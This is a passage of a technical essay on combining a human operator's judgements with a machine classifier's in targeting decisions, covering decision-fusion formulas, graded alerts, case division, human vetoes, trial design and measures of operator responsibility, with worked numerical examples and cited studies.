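In 1986, Chair and Varshney derived the best rule for combining yes-or-no verdicts from detectors that judge separately. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* describes the rule as a weighted average of the verdicts, with weights that depend on each detector's error rates. The rule is Bayes' theorem in logarithmic form, which turns the multiplications into additions. A detector's "yes" adds ln(H/F) to a total, and its "no" adds ln[(1 − H)/(1 − F)], which is negative for any detector better than chance. The system classifies the object as a target if the total exceeds ln β*, where β* is the threshold for a single detector.

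In the running example, the classifier's verdict counts for 2.20 in either direction and the operator's for 1.39. At a base rate of 10%, the four possible combinations look like this:

| Who says "target" | Total | Targets | Non-targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.58 | 72 | 18 |
| Only the classifier | 0.81 | 18 | 72 |
| Only the operator | −0.81 | 8 | 162 |
| Neither | −3.58 | 2 | 648 |

If the two errors are weighted equally, ln β* is 2.20. Only the top row exceeds it, so the formula reproduces the both-yes rule and its 46 errors. When half the objects are targets, ln β* is 0. The formula then confirms exactly the objects the classifier nominates, so it makes the same 100 errors as the classifier.

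The operator's verdict carries less weight than the classifier's, so the formula follows the classifier whenever ln β* lies between −0.81 and 0.81. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, this range covers every base rate from 31% to 69%. At a base rate of 10%, it covers the cases in which a miss is between 4 and 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm is more than four times as bad as a miss, the formula confirms no targets at that base rate, because even the objects that both the operator and the classifier call targets are valid only four times in five.

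A second operator would change this, since two votes weighted 1.39 each outweigh one weighted 2.20. The errors would fall from 100 to 72 if half the objects were targets and all three judged independently. But two people looking at the same image are unlikely to make independent errors.

The rule also requires each detector's miss and false-alarm probabilities, which a military user may not have. *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* notes that these are not readily available in practice and proposes estimating them by using the combined decisions as a guide to the truth. If the operator and the classifier share errors, this method may count some of those errors as correct answers.

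Shared errors also make the formula inaccurate. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends the 1986 rule to correlated verdicts, but using the extension also requires knowing the correlations. If the verdicts in the running example have a correlation of 0.3, the odds that an object approved by both operator and classifier is valid are 1.5 to 1, but the original formula gives 4 to 1. If a wrongful strike is two or three times as bad as a miss, the original formula would approve all strikes on these objects when it should approve none.

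### Adding degrees of confidence

A formula can combine the two judgements more accurately if it receives graded evidence. The next table assumes that errors are independent, that misses and false alarms are equally serious, and that any detector giving only a yes or a no keeps its original threshold.

| What the formula receives | Errors per 1,000 (half are targets) | Errors per 1,000 (one in ten is a target) |
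|---|---|---|
| A yes or no from each | 100 | 46 |
| Operator's graded evidence, classifier's yes or no | 82 | 46 |
| Operator's yes or no, classifier's score | 73 | 37 |
| Graded evidence from both | 63 | 32 |

The classifier's score is more useful than the operator's confidence because the classifier is the more sensitive detector. The score is also easier to obtain, since the software already computes it. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers developed algorithms for the case in the third row, where a person supplies only a label and the model supplies probabilities.

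Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested combination by formula on photographs. They asked 145 people to sort distorted images into 16 categories, such as boat, truck and bear, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same 4,800 images. A statistical model estimated from images with known labels how accurate the people and networks were and how strongly their scores were correlated, then used these estimates to combine their answers.

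On the most distorted images, combining only the labels from people and networks gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding people's confidence raised accuracy to 68.6%, while adding the networks' scores instead raised it to 70.7%. Adding both, along with a correction for the categories that people and networks each tended to confuse, raised it to 74.8%. On the least distorted images, the same additions raised accuracy from 89.5% to 93.3%.

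A person's underlying scores correlated at about 0.4 with a network's, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person and a network could therefore do better than two people or two networks, even when one member of the mixed pair was less accurate. Beating those pairs is normally harder than beating the better member of the mixed pair alone. The advantage appeared only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy, and Steyvers and colleagues calculate that it would have limits even if the person's and the network's errors were unrelated.

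In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the least and most distorted images with logistic regression, a simpler formula than the Bayesian model that learns one weight for each member's confidence-weighted vote. Logistic regression beat the Bayesian model on the least distorted images. On the most distorted images, where most of the networks were better than people, adding a person always improved a team of one or two networks.

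In that analysis, removing the confidence ratings did not worsen the results, apparently because the networks gave nearly all their answers high confidence scores. Confidence did matter in a second task, where neuroscientists and language models chose which of two versions of a research abstract was the original. Adding a person always helped when the formula used confidence, but not when it used the choices alone. The Chair–Varshney calculation shows why this can happen in a pair. When the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the weaker partner's choice alone cannot change the result.

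The researchers chose language models that were only slightly better than the experts, because a person can add little to a much better model. Both studies also had labelled examples for learning the weights. A formula trained on last month's imagery would lack examples of the new camouflage if an adversary had since changed it.

### Alerts that show how sure the machine is

If an operator must make the decision, the classifier can report more than a yes or a no. Suppose the screen in the running example labels the 81 higher-scoring nominations, most of them targets, as "likely" and the other 99 as "possible". An operator with the best criterion for each group would make about 35 errors per 1,000 objects, compared with 46 with plain nominations and 32 with exact scores. Two levels therefore provide most of the benefit of exact scores, if the operator uses them well.

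Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, found that people treat alert levels differently. Their participants filled in orders for a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system checked the product. One group received a single red alarm that was right 43% of the time. For another group, the system divided the same alerts into red alarms, which were right 88% of the time, and amber warnings, which were right 29%. People with the single alarm acted on about 70% of its alerts. Those with the graded system acted on 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions.

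These participants had no evidence except the alert. When others could check the raw data, the graded system's advantage in accuracy disappeared. Its users still did better at the ordering task, because they checked only 37% of the red alarms, while users of the plain system checked 92% of all alerts. A targeting operator has imagery to check, so this second condition is the closer comparison, although checking in the experiment gave a definite answer and checking imagery often doesn't.

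Saving time in this way can be dangerous. If the operator in the running example accepted every "likely" nomination without inspecting it and examined only the "possible" ones at the usual criterion, inspections would fall from 180 to 99 and total errors from 46 to 44, but the number of non-targets confirmed would rise from 18 to 30.

A follow-up study by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, added a fourth alert level. The 44 students who took part again saw only the alerts. They made the fewest wrong decisions with four levels and the most with the binary alarm. The graded systems reduced unnecessary repairs but not missed faults.

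The reported response rates imply that users made about 35 wrong decisions per 100 containers with the plain alarm, 23 with three alert levels and 19 with four. The best possible user would have made 30, 18 and 18, so the fourth level would not have helped that user. Real users mostly acted on the top two alert levels and ignored the lowest. Wiczorek and colleagues acknowledge that a plain alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked as well. Their figures support this, because a plain alarm set at the boundary people seemed to use would also lead to about 18 wrong decisions if everyone obeyed it.

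The result was different when people had evidence of their own. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, gave participants in the dot task a 93%-reliable aid that expressed the strength of its evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, words, or words with a visual display. Performance was similar across formats and matched some of the least efficient models. Even participants who saw the likelihood ratio, which is the number a formula would combine with their own evidence, did not combine the two well.

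Graded alerts help people choose which alerts to act on or examine, but there is much less evidence that they help people weigh an alert against what they see for themselves.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, suggests that the better format depends on the aid's reliability. Participants searched X-ray images of baggage, 30% of which contained a target, with an aid that gave either a two-level verdict ("danger" or "safe") or four levels of advice. Their sensitivity rose as the two-level aid's reliability increased from 70% to 80% and 90%, but with the four-level aid it rose between 70% and 80% and fell at 90%. Zhou proposes that detailed advice adds needless mental work when the machine is nearly always right, and recommends switching formats as reliability changes.

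That recommendation is based on only six people at each level of reliability. Each person used both formats, but different people worked at 80% and 90%, so the fall may reflect differences between the groups. Response times showed no reliable difference, so the explanation about mental work has no direct support.

### Letting the machine decide the clear cases

When a formula combines the operator's yes or no with the classifier's score, the operator's answer does not affect the result for most objects. In the running example at a base rate of 10%, the formula confirms 49 high-scoring objects and rejects 867 low-scoring ones whatever the operator says. The operator's answer matters only for the 84 objects in between. If the operator inspects only those 84 and the classifier decides the rest, the result is the same 37 errors as with the formula, with fewer than half the inspections that the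 both-yes rule requires.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this kind of division in online fact-checking. Participants were paid for accuracy and could search the web while judging whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI was GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, without internet access. The researchers adjusted its probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements it gave a 0.7 probability of being true were true.

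In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. They classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by following the AI. People did worse than the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. But when the probability was 50%, and the AI's classification was no better than chance, people were right 62% of the time.

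The researchers used this pattern to design several arrangements and tested them on new participants, 2,000 in all:

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, with a three-level signal from the AI | 72.5% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI on clear cases, people on the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
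| The AI on clear cases, people on the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

Showing people the AI's probability on the doubtful cases added only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. People learn little from a doubtful prediction and do not make full use of a confident one. Dividing the cases also reduced the average human time per statement, across all statements, from about 45 seconds to 20 with the AI's probability and 16 without it. The three-level signal did as well as the exact probability, which agrees with the calculation for two-level nominations.

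Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how well a formula could do by combining the AI's probabilities with the judgements of people who had seen those probabilities. It reached 75.3%, hardly better than dividing the cases. They did not test such a system on participants, and they warn that people whose answers feed a formula might exaggerate them to get the result they want.

The results come from a task in which, unlike in targeting, people could look up facts that the AI could not and both kinds of error counted equally. An operator looking at the same image as the classifier may find the same cases doubtful. Participants without AI help were slightly better on statements the AI was confident about, so people may do worse than their average on the doubtful cases they receive. If the operator in the running example had a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30 on the 84 doubtful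 objects, total errors would rise from 37 to 45, not far below the classifier's own 48 or 49.

A change in the base rate would be more harmful. Of the 49 objects that the machine confirms by itself in the running example, about 7% are not targets. If the same thresholds were used in an area where one object in a hundred is a target, about 45% of the automatic confirmations would be wrong. Recalibration can correct for slow changes in the data, as Agarwal and colleagues note, but a targeting system can move to a different area overnight.

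### What a human veto does to the error

One objection to both the formula and the division of cases is that a person no longer decides on every strike. With the formula, the operator's judgement is only one input to the decision. If half of 1,000 objects are targets, the Chair–Varshney rule leads to strikes on 130 objects that the operator judged to be non-targets, 40 of which are in fact non-targets. When the machine decides the clear cases, nobody looks at the highest-scoring objects before the strike.

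*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* observes that, ethical and legal considerations aside, it is unclear why a person should take part if people could do better just by following a more accurate AI. Those considerations are central in targeting, and using the operator's judgement as one input to a formula may not satisfy the US and British policies that Douer and Meyer describe.

A person can keep a final veto over every strike the system proposes, but the effect depends on how the person uses it. If the operator vetoes all 130 of those objects, the result is the same as under the both-yes rule. The veto prevents 40 wrongful strikes but loses 90 valid targets, so total errors rise from 100 to 150.

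Such a veto is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than 2.25 times as bad as a miss. But a formula that used that weighting would already require both the operator and the classifier to identify a target. If operators constantly want to overrule a formula, its designers may have given too little weight to wrongful strikes.

The next table shows the effect of a veto when the machine decides the clear cases. One object in ten is a target, and misses and false alarms count equally. In the last row, the operator also examines the 49 objects that the machine would otherwise confirm alone, and judges them as if unaided.

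| Arrangement | Objects a person examines | Targets confirmed | Non-targets confirmed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must say yes | 180 | 72 | 18 | 46 |
| Machine decides clear cases | 84 | 76 | 13 | 37 |
| The same, with a veto | 133 | 67 | 10 | 43 |

The veto prevents about three wrongful strikes and loses nine valid targets. The pair still does better than under the both-yes rule, but loses about two thirds of the improvement. An operator who knew that 93% of these 49 objects were valid, and adjusted the criterion fully, would reject less than one target and less than one non-target on average, and the total would stay between 36 and 37. If the operator shifted the criterion only half the optimal distance, as people did in the dot task, the veto would lose about two targets and prevent about two wrongful strikes.

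A veto therefore need not reduce accuracy much, but in this calculation it also adds very little. Its main value would have to come from evidence that the model leaves out, such as a report that a school bus is using the road. An operator who reserves the veto for such evidence and for obvious mistakes would use it rarely. The ideal operator in this example rejects about one in 40 of the machine's confirmations, while an operator who judges them as if unaided rejects about one in four.

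## Estimating joint error from trial data

The running example assumes operator rates of 0.80 and 0.20. For a real system, these rates and the joint rates of the operator and classifier would have to come from a trial. A useful trial scores the classifier alone, the operator alone, and the operator working with the classifier, all on the same objects.

### Three sets of verdicts

Aided and unaided scores have to come from the same objects, because some objects are harder than others. The report on the radar trial by See and colleagues gave no unaided score for the same images, so readers cannot separate the effect of false boxes from that of harder images.

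Medicine has the most developed rules for such trials. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers programs that mark suspicious features in scans. It recommends how developers should show that a program improves the performance of the people reading the scans. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a book chapter for regulatory specialists, describes the usual design as a direct comparison of a reader with and without the device. That design doesn't test the classifier alone, which the FDA covers in separate guidance. A targeting trial needs to measure the operator alone, the classifier alone and the two together, because the pair can outperform the operator and still do worse than the classifier.

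The FDA also lists details that can change the result, including when the marks appear, their size, shape and number, and what the reader knows about the abnormalities the program is designed to mark. Workload can change it too. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), a paper on dividing cases between a person and a machine, treats the operator's hit and false-alarm rates as functions of task load and obtains them from calibration experiments. Rates measured when an operator reviews 20 nominations an hour may not hold when the operator reviews 200 an hour.

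The trial also needs a record of what each object really was, made without relying on the operator's or the classifier's verdict. If the analyst who makes this record can see how the classifier marked the object, some mistakes shared by the operator and the classifier may be scored as correct.

### Why separately measured rates mislead

Developers can calculate the joint false-alarm rate without a joint trial, by multiplying the classifier's rate by the operator's, only if the two err independently within each class. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) calls this an idealised setting that many real deployments may not match. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) notes that similar assumptions are common in research on people and AI, and uses one to prove a result about teams.

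In a confirmation system, the operator sees only the non-targets that the classifier has wrongly nominated. In the earlier example with lookalikes such as decoys, half of all non-targets were lookalikes, but nine in ten of the wrongly nominated ones were. An operator with a false-alarm rate of 20% on non-targets in general would have a rate of 33% on the wrongly nominated ones.

Strigini and colleagues avoid the independence assumption by measuring the reader's miss rate separately for cancers that the program marked and cancers that it did not. They then weight the two rates by how often each case arises. For false confirmations in a system that shows only nominations, the same approach gives

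F(team) = F_C × F(operator, on nominated non-targets)

This multiplication is always valid because the second rate comes from the objects the operator will face. The operator should judge these objects in the working interface, mixed with valid nominations in realistic proportions.

The box itself may also change the operator's judgement. A trial can separate this effect from that of harder objects by having operators judge the nominated non-targets once with the box and once without, preferably weeks apart. In the next table, the first two rows use the lookalike example and the last rate is invented.

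| Non-targets shown | Box visible? | Share the operator calls targets | Predicted false confirmations per 1,000 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-targets | No | 20% | 18 |
| Nominated non-targets | No | 33% | 30 |
| Nominated non-targets | Yes | 50% | 45 |

The rise from 18 to 30 comes from shared difficulty. The rise from 30 to 45 comes from the operator's response to the box, which training or a different display might reduce. A developer who knew only the first and last rows could not tell which problem to work on.

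Radiology offers a precedent for concentrating on the machine's mistakes. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied mammogram readers' decisions when a program's output was wrong. Bartlett and McCarley cite this study as an example of how people may do worse with an aid than without one.

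Concentrating on false nominations also gives a more precise estimate from the same number of operator judgments. Suppose that operators can judge only 150 non-targets. If the trial draws these at random, the pair in the running example should confirm about three, and a result of three gives a 95% interval of 0.4% to 5.7% for the pair's false-alarm rate. The developer can instead run the classifier over an archive of 9,000 non-targets, which takes only computing time, and show operators 150 of the roughly 900 it nominates. If they confirm 20% of these, the interval for the pair narrows to about 1.3% to 2.7%.

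### What a trial of nominations leaves out

Many trials, and most operational records, would cover only what the classifier nominated. If an operator reviews the running example's 180 nominations and confirms 72 targets and 18 non-targets, the false discovery rate is 20%. The pair's hit rate is unknown because nobody has counted the targets that the classifier missed. The pair found 72% of all targets if the classifier missed 10 and 38% if it missed 100, but the record of nominations would be the same in both cases.

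The pair's false-alarm rate is also missing, because calculating it requires the number of non-targets that the classifier did not nominate. Such a trial does provide the operator's hit and false-alarm rates on nominated objects. Multiplying these by the classifier's corresponding rates, from a test on fully labelled images of the same kind, gives the pair's hit and false-alarm rates.

Strike records contain even less information. They can give a false discovery rate if someone later establishes what each strike hit, but they omit the 18 valid nominations that the operator rejected.

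Without a labelled test set, an evaluator can check some of the 820 objects that the classifier passed over. A random sample of 100 is a weak check because it has about a one in four chance of containing none of the 10 missed targets. Choosing objects by classifier score is more efficient. In the equal-variance model, the 112 highest-scoring passed-over objects contain about 6 of the 10 missed targets, so an evaluator could check all 112 and a random sample of the rest.

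### Rates of zero and the rule of three

An operator who confirms none of the false nominations in a trial has a false-alarm rate of 0, and z(0) is minus infinity, so d′ has no finite value. A hit rate of 1 causes the same problem. A common correction, applied to both classes of object for every operator, adds 0.5 to the number of "target" answers and 1 to the number of objects, so that no rate is exactly 0 or 1.

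The correction makes d′ computable, but the estimate then depends on the size of the trial. If an operator confirms 24 of 30 valid nominations and none of 30 false ones, the corrected rates are 24.5/31 and 0.5/31, which give a d′ of 2.95. If the operator instead confirms 120 of 150 valid nominations and none of 150 false ones, d′ is 3.55. Both trials have an observed hit rate of 80% and no false alarms, and they differ only in the number of objects. The corrected false-alarm rate is unsuitable for forecasting wrongful strikes, because the half error in its numerator was added by the correction rather than observed.

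For that forecast, an upper bound is more informative. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives an upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the system makes no false confirmations in 150 non-targets, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 2%.

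The pair in the running example wrongly confirms 18 of 900 non-targets, a false-alarm rate of 2%. A perfect score on 150 random non-targets bounds the pair's rate at about 2%, so it barely rules that pair out. A perfect score on 150 non-targets that the classifier had nominated would be much stronger evidence. It would bound the operator's false-alarm rate on nominated non-targets at 2%. Because the classifier nominates 10% of non-targets, the bound on the pair's rate would be 0.10 × 0.02, or 0.2%, which is fewer than two of the 900.

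The bound loosens quickly when the evaluator divides the data into subgroups. The FDA cites a requirement for enough test cases in each important subgroup to characterise performance there, with confidence intervals. If the 150 non-targets came equally from five types of terrain, making no errors on the 30 from one terrain would bound the error rate there at only about 10%. The rule also assumes independent trials. If ten operators each judged the same 15 images, their 150 judgements would not be independent, because only 15 different images could have deceived them.

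### Operators who differ

Pooling all operators' answers treats them as one person, while analysing each operator separately leaves very little data per person. A hierarchical model does neither. It assumes that the operators' true rates come from a common distribution, estimates how spread out that distribution is, and moves each person's result towards the group average. In a simple version,

estimated rate = w × operator's own rate + (1 − w) × group average

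w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true rates across operators, and s² is the variance in one operator's observed rate due to chance. The estimate of τ² is the variation between operators' observed rates that chance alone cannot explain.

Suppose that 20 operators each judge 30 false nominations and confirm 20% of them on average, and that their true confirmation rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Then τ² is 0.01, s² is about 0.005 and w is about two thirds. The model estimates a rate of about 33% for an operator who confirmed 40%, and about 7% for one who confirmed none, since that operator is probably careful but was also lucky.

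The model also gives a more realistic margin of error. Treating the 600 judgements as independent puts the average rate between 17% and 23%. Allowing for differences between operators widens that range to between 15% and 25%, which is about as precise as an estimate from 213 independent judgements. Doubling the number of operators would cut the margin from 5.4 percentage points to 3.8, while doubling the number of objects per operator would cut it only to 4.9. If all the operators see the same images, the model needs a similar term for differences between images.

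Pooling data across operators is especially misleading for d′. If two operators both have a d′ of 1.68, but one has a criterion of −1 and the other a criterion of +1, their average hit rate is 0.70 and their average false-alarm rate is 0.30. The pooled d′ is then 1.06, which is lower than either operator's. A hierarchical model can estimate sensitivity and criterion separately for each operator and describe how both vary across operators.

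Opposite effects on different operators can also cancel out in an average. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) found no significant average effect of a computer aid on mammogram readers. The aid helped readers who were less able to tell cancers from healthy cases and hindered the more able ones. Since each nomination in a targeting system goes to a particular operator, a trial should report the spread between operators as well as the mean.

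### Applying a result where targets are rarer

The false discovery rate depends on how common targets are, so a rate measured in a trial with one target in ten objects has to be recalculated for an area where targets are rarer. The formula for the false discovery rate gives the new value, provided that the pair's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. The next table shows the results for the pair with a hit rate of 0.72 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02.

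| Base rate | Targets confirmed per 10,000 objects | Non-targets confirmed | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,600 | 100 | 3% |
| 10% | 720 | 180 | 20% |
| 1% | 72 | 198 | 73% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 200 | 97% |

Wrongful confirmations hardly change between the last three rows, while valid ones dwindle.

Fixed rates are a strong assumption. Strigini and colleagues point out that cancers made up a much higher share of cases in a trial of a breast-screening aid than in the screened population, where the share is below 1%, and that this may have changed how readers behaved. Evaluators often have little choice but to raise the share, because, as the FDA notes, a field test may need an impractical number of patients when a disease is very rare.

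An operator who notices that targets are rare may become stricter, which would lower both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. At a base rate of 1%, full adjustment would reduce the false discovery rate from 73% to about 31%, but the pair would then find only a quarter of the targets. Half the adjustment would reduce it to about 55%. A new area may also have different non-targets. If it had so many lookalikes that the pair's false-alarm rate doubled, and the operator did not adjust, the false discovery rate would rise from 73% to 85%. A forecast for a new area should therefore include several such cases.

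The base rate itself may be unknown. It can be estimated from N, the share of objects that the classifier nominates:

p = (N − F_C) / (H_C − F_C)

If the classifier in the running example nominates 10.8% of objects, the formula gives a base rate of 1%. But nearly all those nominations are false alarms, so a small change in the false-alarm rate has a large effect on the estimate. If the false-alarm rate were 0.11 in the new area instead of 0.10, the classifier would nominate about 11.8% of objects, and the formula would give a base rate of 2.2% even though the true rate was still 1%.

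### A forecast before the joint trial

Separate tests of the classifier and the operator can still help decide whether a joint trial is worth running. The optimal criterion model gives the low end of the forecast for joint error. The high end comes from coin flip and probability matching, the inefficient strategies that came closest to people's behaviour in the laboratory.

The next table applies them to the running example when the operator sees only nominations and one object in ten is a target.

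| Assumed strategy | Targets confirmed | Non-targets confirmed | False discovery rate | Total errors per 1,000 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal criterion | 72 | 18 | 20% | 46 |
| Coin flip | 81 | 54 | 40% | 73 |
| Probability matching | 88 | 83 | 48% | 95 |

Probability matching does worse than coin flipping here because an operator using it accepts nearly all the nominations, and only half of them are valid. It did better when half the objects were targets and the operator saw all of them. A forecaster should compute both and use the worse result.

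If the commander can tolerate 100 errors per 1,000 objects, the operator and classifier pass even at the high end of the estimated error range. If the limit is 40, even optimal performance fails, and the developer should change the system before paying for a joint trial. If the limit is 60, whether the pair passes depends on how operators behave, which only a joint trial can show.

All three rows assume independent errors, so the favourable end is too optimistic if there are many lookalikes. In the lookalike example, the count for probability matching would rise only from 83 to 84, because an operator using that strategy already accepts almost everything. An operator who stopped looking could confirm all 90, so the unfavourable end is not a worst case either.

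### How much of the outcome the operator determines

The same records can show how much the operator influences the outcome. Douer and Meyer call this influence causal responsibility and distinguish it from the duties an organisation assigns the operator and from legal liability. They warn that an operator may be fully liable for an outcome he or she barely affected.

Their measure uses entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. If the possible outcomes of X have probabilities p(x), the entropy, written here as S to avoid confusion with the hit rate, is

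S(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. Let Y be the classifier's verdict and X the operator's decision to attack or not. The operator's responsibility is

Resp = S(X | Y) / S(X) = [S(X, Y) − S(Y)] / S(X)

where S(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the classifier's verdict is known, and S(X, Y) is the entropy of the two together. (The 2019 paper prints the entropy of X where that of Y belongs in the last expression.)

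In the running example with nominations only, the classifier nominates 18% of the objects, and the neutral operator confirms half of them. A nomination therefore leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and a pass-over leaves none, so S(X | Y) is 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0 = 0.18 bits. The pair attacks 9% of all objects, so S(X) is 0.44 bits. The operator's responsibility is 0.18/0.44, or 41%. An operator whose criterion had drifted to −2, and who confirmed 169 of the 180 nominations, would have a responsibility of about 9%.

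An operator who decided each nomination by tossing a coin would also confirm half of them and have a responsibility of 41%. Responsibility measures how far decisions depart from the classifier's verdicts, whether or not the departures are improvements. An organisation can therefore compute it from ordinary logs without knowing which objects were valid targets. Because it does not measure whether decisions were correct, it cannot replace the error rates.

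In 2019, Douer and Meyer compared three versions of responsibility. The theoretical version assumes an ideal operator, the measured version comes from what people do, and the felt version averages three questionnaire ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. They calculated the theoretical and measured versions for the 60 students who inspected rectangles with a weak and a strong aid, leaving out the practice trials.

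| Student's d′ | Aid's d′ | Theoretical | Measured | Felt (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The four combinations rank in the same order in all three versions. The theoretical and observed results differ most in the second row, where weak observers worked with the strong aid.

In a second experiment, 30 other students, all with a d′ of 1, used two aids that both had a d′ of 2.3. One aid's threshold matched the students' payoffs. The other's was so lenient that it flagged 65% of intact items, and only 51% of its alarms were right. Theoretical responsibility was 12% with the matched aid and 73% with the lenient one, and measured responsibility was 43% and 85%. The students' d′ was 2.0 with the matched aid and 1.0 with the lenient one. A designer could therefore raise an operator's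 measured responsibility by making the classifier's verdicts less useful.

Across the six group averages, measured responsibility correlated at 0.98 with theoretical responsibility and at 0.94 with felt responsibility. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judge their own contribution quite accurately. The ratings support this only for comparisons between conditions, because a rating of 4 does not correspond to any particular percentage. Douer and Meyer's further analysis suggests that the students based their ratings more on how good the aid seemed than on how much they had contributed. Operators who say they feel in control may therefore mainly be reporting a low opinion of the classifier.

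An inquiry into one wrongful strike needs a different measure, because the probabilities needed to calculate entropy cannot be estimated from a single event. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two measures for this purpose. One compares the conclusion supported by all the evidence with the conclusions supported by the machine's information alone and by the person's own information alone. The person's share of responsibility is larger when the full conclusion is closer to the one based on the person's own information.

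The other measure rates how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the operator knew. It equals e^(−d), where d is the difference in expected value between the best available action and the chosen one. An action that falls short by 0.1 units scores 0.90, but if the inquiry multiplies all its values by ten, the same action scores 0.37. The score therefore depends on the units, which an inquiry would have to choose and justify before examining the operator's decision.
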